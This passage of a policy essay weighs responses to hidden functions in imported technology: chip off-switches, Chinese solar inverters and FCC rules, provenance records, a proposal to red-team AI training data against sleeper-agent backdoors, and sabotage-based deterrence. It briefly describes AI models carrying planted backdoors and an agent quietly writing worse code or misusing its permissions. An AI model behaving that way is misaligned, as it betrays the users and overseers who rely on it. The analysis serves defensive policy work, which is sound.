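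One reply is to publish the design of the part that enforces the rules. Petrie and colleagues recommend open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which anyone can inspect for hidden functions. The buyer would still have to confirm that the delivered chip matches the published design, which is much easier if the control is a small separate processor than if it consists of thousands of blocks scattered across a large AI chip. Either way, the rest of the AI chip's design remains secret and could contain another off-switch.

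Protection against tampering also makes chips harder to inspect. A control that has to resist a smuggler with a laboratory may wipe its keys or permanently disable the chip when anyone opens it, including an honest buyer inspecting it. The buyer can destroy a sample, but if the seller had altered only 1% of a large delivery, the buyer would need to destroy about 300 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of including an altered one.

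The two sides could instead supervise manufacturing together. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design, production or packaging the most serious threat from a government, because it would affect a whole production run. Observers from both sides could pick samples at the factory and seal the rest. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips with features below 14 nanometres, so there would be few places to watch. But the observers might learn the design and manufacturing secrets that American export controls protect. Joint supervision seems more realistic for a small control processor than for an entire Nvidia chip.

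A control that can report on a chip but not disable it would reduce the harm from a mistake or a broken promise. Engineers could put the reporting function in read-only memory so that nobody could add functions to it later, but then nobody could repair its security flaws either. The buyer would also still have to check that nothing else on the chip could shut it down. On-site audits, or power meters outside the operator's control, avoid this problem because they don't require changes to the chip, though they reveal less about what each chip is doing.

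### Rules that change only by agreement

The most ambitious reply is FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee). Petrie and colleagues propose putting a "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and everything it communicates with, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor would have access to all instructions and data going in and out of the chip. It could count the operations in a training run, record digital fingerprints of the training data, and help prove that certain operations did not happen. Some operations would need approval from all, or a majority, of a chosen group of governments.

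Sharing control of the off-switch through FlexHEG takes the decision away from a single seller, but a lot depends on the voting rules. If five governments must all approve each licence renewal, any one of them can stop everybody's chips by refusing. If the chips run until all five vote to stop them, a government that breaks the rules can veto its own punishment. With majority voting, three governments can switch off the chips of the other two, so a government that expects to lose the vote is still at risk from the off-switch.

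It is also far from ready. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues are confident some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support less sophisticated rules. They also say fully automatic compliance checks are unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see them as violating their sovereignty. Ansari grades FlexHEG's verification functions as "requires R&D" and calls approval of training runs by several parties speculative. Nobody has built a prototype of such an approval system or settled what should happen when one government doesn't answer.

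### Agreed and imposed controls

The X-ray scanner at the Votkinsk missile plant was acceptable because the Soviet Union had agreed to it, could object to how it worked, and had its own inspectors in Utah. A chip control on similar terms would apply to both sides' chips. Each side could study the design, take samples from the factory and block changes to the rules. The samples could still miss a hidden function, but neither side would have to rely only on the other's promises.

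The Chip Security Act offers foreign buyers no such role. The United States would set the requirement, and a buyer could accept it or do without the chips. That doesn't make a location check sabotage, and a documented one is much less threatening than an off-switch. But the buyer has to trust the seller about what else the firmware can do, as Britain would have had to trust Huawei if it had never seen the source code.

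An imposed control also works only while buyers need the seller's chips. Transformer notes that compulsory tracking could make Chinese competitors such as Huawei more attractive, although in 2025 they were still far behind. Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into the hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread. Counting from April 2026, they would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. If China can make enough good chips by then, American controls will not cover those chips, and controlling them would require an agreement that China has accepted.

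## What do governments do when inspection cannot prove absence?

Foreign buyers of AI chips have to trust the United States as the seller, but in solar power the United States is the buyer. An *inverter* converts the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that the grid carries, and most of the world's inverters come from China. Manufacturers can usually update and repair them over the internet, and somebody could use the same connection to switch them off.

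### Radios missing from the documents

In May 2025 Reuters' *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* reported that American experts had taken Chinese inverters apart and found communication devices that the product documents did not list. They also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Power companies usually put a firewall between their inverters and the internet, but a separate radio could bypass it.

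The story relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not determine how many devices the experts had examined. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo" (*Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, 2025). By December, a letter to the Commerce Department on Rep. Fulcher's website described the devices as something the investigation had "revealed" (Office of Rep. Fulcher, 2025).

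The Energy Department's laboratories then inspected about 30 inverters and found "no definitive evidence" of deliberately added malicious wireless functions, Groom reported for Reuters in February 2026. Two inverters differed from their documents, but the department judged the differences harmless and unintentional. The documents often list only the communication features that are switched on, which may explain the differences, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026).

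Thirty inspections are too few to rule out rare sabotage. Even if the department chose its inverters at random, finding nothing in 30 is consistent with malicious devices in up to about 10% of the inverters it sampled from. The department shared its report with parts of the industry but did not publish it, so outsiders can't check which models it covered. It was also looking for wireless hardware, but a harmful update could arrive through the connection that the documents describe.

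### The American restriction

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that it won't authorise for sale. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added foreign-produced inverters and advanced robots. The government argued that ordinary remote connectivity "could enable foreign firms to turn off the inverters" or let hackers exploit them. This concern doesn't depend on a secret radio, so the Energy Department's clean result doesn't contradict the restriction. Buyers know about the connectivity and want it, as with the update channel in Oslo's buses.

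However, the restriction leaves most of that worry in place, and it did not immediately make the American grid any less exposed. *Foreign Inverter Ban* (Martin, 2026) explains that companies can keep selling any model the FCC authorised earlier, and those authorisations don't expire. Nobody has to remove an installed inverter. The FCC also lets manufacturers update the software on already authorised models to protect consumers. Allowing these updates is sensible, since unrepaired security flaws are dangerous too, but a hostile manufacturer would send a harmful function by the same route.

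The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, wants the FCC to revoke the old approvals as well, arguing that the older equipment is "functionally identical and equally dangerous". That follows if the threat is real. But FDD's *FCC Confronts Chinese-Produced Power Inverters and Robots* (2026) bases its case for the threat partly on a claim that Norwegian officials remotely disabled Chinese electric buses, and the Oslo operator that tested the buses described no such trial.

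Replacing the equipment would also take years. Chinese companies account for two-thirds of the world's inverter exports, and companies based in the United States supplied only 7% of American shipments in 2020. *US ban on Chinese inverters would harm local power industry, firms warn* (Xu, 2026) reports the Chinese manufacturer Sungrow's claim that the United States could need five years to build its own supply chain. Sungrow has an interest in saying so, but *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) also reports that American factories can't yet meet demand.

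China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of having "overstretched the concept of national security" and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. FCC's "Covered List" expansion discriminates against Chinese products* (2026). FCC Commissioner Anna Gomez, who supports protecting American networks, was also critical, saying companies had complained to her about a "haphazard and chaotic" rollout of changes to the list (Casper (2026), in *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters*). On 20 August, just over three weeks after the original notice, the FCC (2026) issued a new definition.

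| | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Inverters covered | Any that can communicate remotely | Only those designed to run in parallel with the public grid |
| Type of connection | Wi-Fi, cellular, Bluetooth or "similar" | Wired connections too, and inverters built to accept a communication part |
| Exempt as American | Made in the US with mostly American content | Also those eligible for a US manufacturing tax credit |

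The first two changes fit the threat better. An inverter that can't connect to the grid can't disturb it, and without the second change a manufacturer might have avoided the rule by selling the radio separately. The third has less to do with what a device can do. The Department of War (the Pentagon) reasoned that Congress and the president had chosen to treat these inverters as domestic. The tax credit does exclude products that rely materially on certain foreign entities, but that test concerns ownership and supply and doesn't require opening an inverter.

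### Countries, companies or components?

The FCC's rules are based on where a product is made instead of on a list of suspect companies. The robot rule covers mobile, networked machines of more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) that can navigate at least partly by themselves, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). A robot that an American company designs at home and assembles in Germany counts as foreign. Officials therefore don't have to prove that a particular company works for a hostile government, but the rules also shut out allies' products unless the Pentagon approves them.

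The Commerce Department's 2025 rule on connected cars is narrower. It bans communication and self-driving software linked to China or Russia starting with the 2027 model year, and communication hardware linked to either country starting with the 2030 model year. Carmakers can still buy Chinese parts that don't communicate.

European governments have been shifting their focus from whole countries to individual companies. A draft revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act would have let the Union designate countries as cyber risks. In September, *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026) described a possible switch to naming suppliers, and by the end of November the member states had reportedly dropped country designation (Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*). Chinese manufacturers, including Huawei, would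 still face limits in critical infrastructure, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The EU already bars inverters from "high-risk" suppliers in projects that it funds. Naming companies is fairer to other suppliers from the same country. However, officials then need a case against each company they name, and that company may be able to sell through another.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees proposed excluding Chinese open-weight AI models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. According to The Record, their report said that American companies use these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, and that removing them later would take years, which is a good reason to decide early. But the maker of a downloaded model, unlike the maker of an inverter, can't update it or send it commands unless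 the software around it provides a connection. Any danger therefore has to be in the weights already, and the public evidence for that is thin, since the upload that Cohere caught Qwen attempting may well have been an accident.

A ban on models is also harder to enforce. Anyone can fine-tune a Chinese model and rename it, so a contractor may not know which model its coding tool is built on.

Excluding a country does not protect against intruders inside a trusted supplier. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had put a backdoor into software updates from SolarWinds, an American company, and that up to 18,000 customers had installed them. In May 2024 security researcher Vangelis Stykas announced that he had used a phone and a laptop to gain full remote access to solar systems from six manufacturers, according to PV Tech's *Addressing the growing cybersecurity concerns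 within solar*.

I still think exclusion reduces the risk. An intruder has to break into a trusted supplier and stay hidden there, which gives the supplier a chance to notice. A government that can order its own manufacturers to send a harmful update doesn't have to break in, and the update would carry a genuine signature. But the reduction in risk has to be worth the cost, and nobody has published a good estimate of either for inverters.

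### Keeping the equipment and cutting the connection

Lithuania considered banning Chinese equipment from its solar and wind parks but decided against it, partly because the equipment was cheap and already widespread. It chose instead to restrict who can access the equipment. Levi, Paoli and colleagues treat the choice as a trade-off between security, cost and pace in *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity*, a 2026 commentary for the International Energy Agency.

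Lithuania's law bars manufacturers from high-risk countries from remotely accessing solar, wind and battery sites above 100 kilowatts. According to pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar*, the law applied to new sites from May 2025 and gave existing ones until May 2026 to comply. Owners can still buy and install Chinese inverters, but a third party has to handle updates and maintenance.

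The third party can refuse a command to shut down. Harmful updates are harder to block, because recognising one means inspecting its code. The third party could install each update at a few sites first, which would catch an update that fails at once but not one that waits for a date. The law also can't stop a date trigger already in the inverter.

A law like Lithuania's leaves another gap, because its 100-kilowatt limit exempts small home systems. Christoph Podewils, secretary general of the European Solar Manufacturing Council, told DW that control of about 10 gigawatts would be enough to cause major disruption to Europe's grid. A million 10-kilowatt home systems would add up to that. SolarPower Europe, a trade association, therefore wants to limit remote control of small systems once they together exceed a threshold, according to pv Europe.

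Podewils's council represents European manufacturers, who would gain from restrictions on their Chinese competitors. It says Chinese inverters already serve more than 200 gigawatts of European solar capacity, and it wants the whole EU to copy Lithuania's law (PV Tech's *ESMC calls for restriction of remote access to PV inverters from China*). DW notes that no one is known to have used Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

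Buying from several suppliers limits how much any one of them can switch off. Suppose a country has 20 gigawatts of inverters and each supplier has a 5% chance of being compromised.

| | One supplier | Four equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing something | 5% | 19% |
| Chance of losing 10 gigawatts or more | 5% | 1.4% |
| Average loss | 1 gigawatt | 1 gigawatt |

Diversifying suppliers makes small losses more common and large ones rarer. This helps a grid, which can survive a sudden loss up to the size of its reserves. Continental Europe's operators plan for a loss of 3 gigawatts. This benefit depends on the suppliers failing independently, but four brands that share a communication module or an online control service are closer to one supplier. European buyers have alternatives, since PV Tech reports that the region's inverter factories have passed 100 gigawatts of capacity.

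Manual operation helps when everything else has failed. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the computers of three electricity companies. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, and most customers had power again within a few hours. This worked because the switches could be operated by hand and the companies still had people who knew how to do it. It would not work for equipment in a million homes, because engineers could not drive to them all.

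### Signed records and paid attackers

A company can limit an AI agent in similar ways, by blocking its network connections or requiring approval before it deletes anything. Those limits won't stop the agent from writing slightly worse code. To guard against that, the company needs some confidence in how the model was made. *Provenance*, the documented record of who made an item, from what and how, is meant to provide that confidence.

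A developer can calculate a digital fingerprint of each training file, each program and each saved copy of the model, then sign the list with a secret key. If somebody later changes even one weight, the model's fingerprint will no longer match the signed one. The record therefore exposes tampering between the developer and the customer, but not tampering before the developer signed, such as a saboteur planting 250 documents in the training data.

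The record becomes more useful once somebody finds a problem. An investigator who discovers a planted document could look up which models were trained on it, and users of those models would know to withdraw them. Without such records, every model that might have been trained on the same website would be suspect.

In the 2025 policy proposal *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, Miyazono asks the US government to spend $250 million on a pilot. A new AI Security Office, under the defence and commerce departments, would pay one set of teams to attack leading American AI companies and another to defend them. The attackers would try to slip harmless backdoors into training data and to break into the companies' systems. The defenders would try to stop them and would advise the companies on security. Within 60 days the office would award 14 contracts of $10 million and three of $15 million, and the attackers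 would demonstrate their results on released models by day 180. If the pilot went well, a larger programme could add background checks for staff who handle training data or models.

The proposal argues for public money because nobody else has both the motive and the means. AI companies are racing each other, non-profit research groups are small, and IARPA's TrojAI programme addressed the right problem but was too small and did not work closely with the companies. The proposal's claim that there were no known strategies for detecting or preventing such attacks is now too strong, since several methods find simple backdoors.

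Miyazono would judge the pilot partly by how well the attackers' data poisoning worked. I would rather measure how often the defenders found it, because auditors lack a detection rate against someone who is trying to beat them, and a contest could supply one. If the attackers planted 40 backdoors and the defenders found 30, the true detection rate against attackers of that skill would probably be between 60% and 86%. Auditors would then know roughly how often a scan misses a backdoor, at least until attackers improved.

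The pilot would cover only companies that let the teams in, and a foreign supplier has little reason to let Americans attack its training data. American customers also have little reason to trust provenance records that the supplier signs itself. Such records mostly protect people who already trust the developer and worry about tampering by someone else.

### The UN norm and the booby-trap rule

In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the United Nations that states should seek to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions" in information technology. The General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. The norm is voluntary, and no inspectors check compliance. It also doesn't cover misuse of a manufacturer's update channel, which is documented rather than hidden, or of a stolen password, which isn't a function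 of the product.

Amended Protocol II, a 1996 addition to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, prohibits booby-traps and other devices in the form of "apparently harmless portable objects" that are "specifically designed and constructed" to contain explosives. It is binding on its parties, including Israel. After the pager attack in Lebanon, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said that the law prohibits such devices, but some lawyers doubt that the rule covers the pagers.

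One dispute is about how the pagers came to hold explosives. If Israeli agents had them built around the explosive, as most accounts suggest, "designed and constructed" seems to fit. If the agents altered finished pagers, a defender of the operation can argue that they only adapted real ones. The US military's manual on the law of war describes the rule as a way to prevent the mass production of dangerous objects that civilians, especially children, might pick up. Pagers that Hezbollah ordered and issued to its own members don't closely match that description, although children did die.

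Another dispute is about the trigger. The treaty defines a booby-trap as something that goes off when a person disturbs it or does something apparently safe, whereas a message set off the pagers. "Other devices" can be triggered remotely, but they have to be "manually emplaced", and lawyers disagree about whether selling a pager to its victim counts. I think the stronger argument is that the rule applies, because its purpose is to keep people from having to fear everyday objects. Either way, lawyers could not start arguing about the pagers until after they had exploded.

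### Deterrence by sabotage

The most aggressive response is for states to assume they will not be able to trust each other's AI projects and to rely on threats instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI, or risked losing control of it, would expect rivals to disable its project first. The paper describes actions that escalate from spying to covert tampering with training, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally to physical attacks and wider conflict.

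Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this threat of sabotage already exists, because data centres are hard to protect from hackers, insiders or missiles, and that it needs no long treaty negotiations. The threat could also lead states to admit inspectors, since a state that wanted to avoid sabotage would have a reason to show rivals that its data centre was only running consumer services. They recommend such transparency.

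MAIM requires states to recognise a dangerous project, but not to find a hidden function in a model. Monitoring computing power can help them detect a large training run, but it is less useful for detecting a project that depends on a new idea. A state that mistakes an ordinary project for a dangerous one could attack a rival over it.

Deterrence may also require prepositioning, which means gaining access to a rival's systems before an attack is needed. Hendrycks and colleagues list preparing cyberattacks on AI data centres among the technical tasks of deterrence, and an attack that has to work at short notice usually needs such access. Each side would want several footholds, because if each has an independent 50% chance of surviving until the day it is needed, a state with five has a 97% chance that at least one still works. A victim that found a foothold in a power plant would face the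 same problem as American investigators did with Volt Typhoon's intrusions, since the access could be used for a limited threat or to open a war.

Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but the means have to stay secret, because a foothold in a rival's systems is useless once the rival knows where it is. The rival must therefore believe in a weapon it can't be shown. Nuclear deterrence has less of this problem, since a submarine's missiles remain a threat after the enemy has counted them.

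Sabotage on the lower rungs of the ladder has a further problem. Training runs often go wrong on their own, which, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, helps an attacker hide the sabotage. But a developer who blames bad luck will not be deterred and will try again. Tampering with the training data or weights could also make the rival's model behave unpredictably after release, creating the kind of hidden danger that the strategy was supposed to prevent.

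### Which responses work when the search finds nothing?

| Response | What it depends on if nobody finds the function | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion by origin | Guessing correctly which suppliers are hostile | Installed equipment; intruders in trusted suppliers |
| Limiting access and damage | Knowing what the equipment is able to reach | Harm within the permitted limits; date triggers, unless something else contains the damage |
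| Provenance | An honest developer with clean inputs | Anything harmful that the developer signed for unknowingly |
| Norms and deterrence | The attacker's fear of being identified later | Attackers who expect to stay unidentified or don't care |

Limiting the damage is the most dependable of these, because it works the same way against a hostile manufacturer, an intruder and an accidental flaw. It is also the only one that officials can test in full without a real attack. For example, a grid operator can disconnect one supplier's inverters when demand is low and observe the effect. Excluding suppliers also makes sense where a failure would be catastrophic and alternatives exist, as with the control systems of large power stations. I would rely least on norms and threats, because they depend on an attacker's reasoning, which outsiders cannot check.

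Limits reduce a product's usefulness more when the product needs more freedom to do its job. An inverter can work for months without any contact with its maker. An AI agent that manages a company's software needs permission to read, change and run the code, and a hidden function could use those same permissions.
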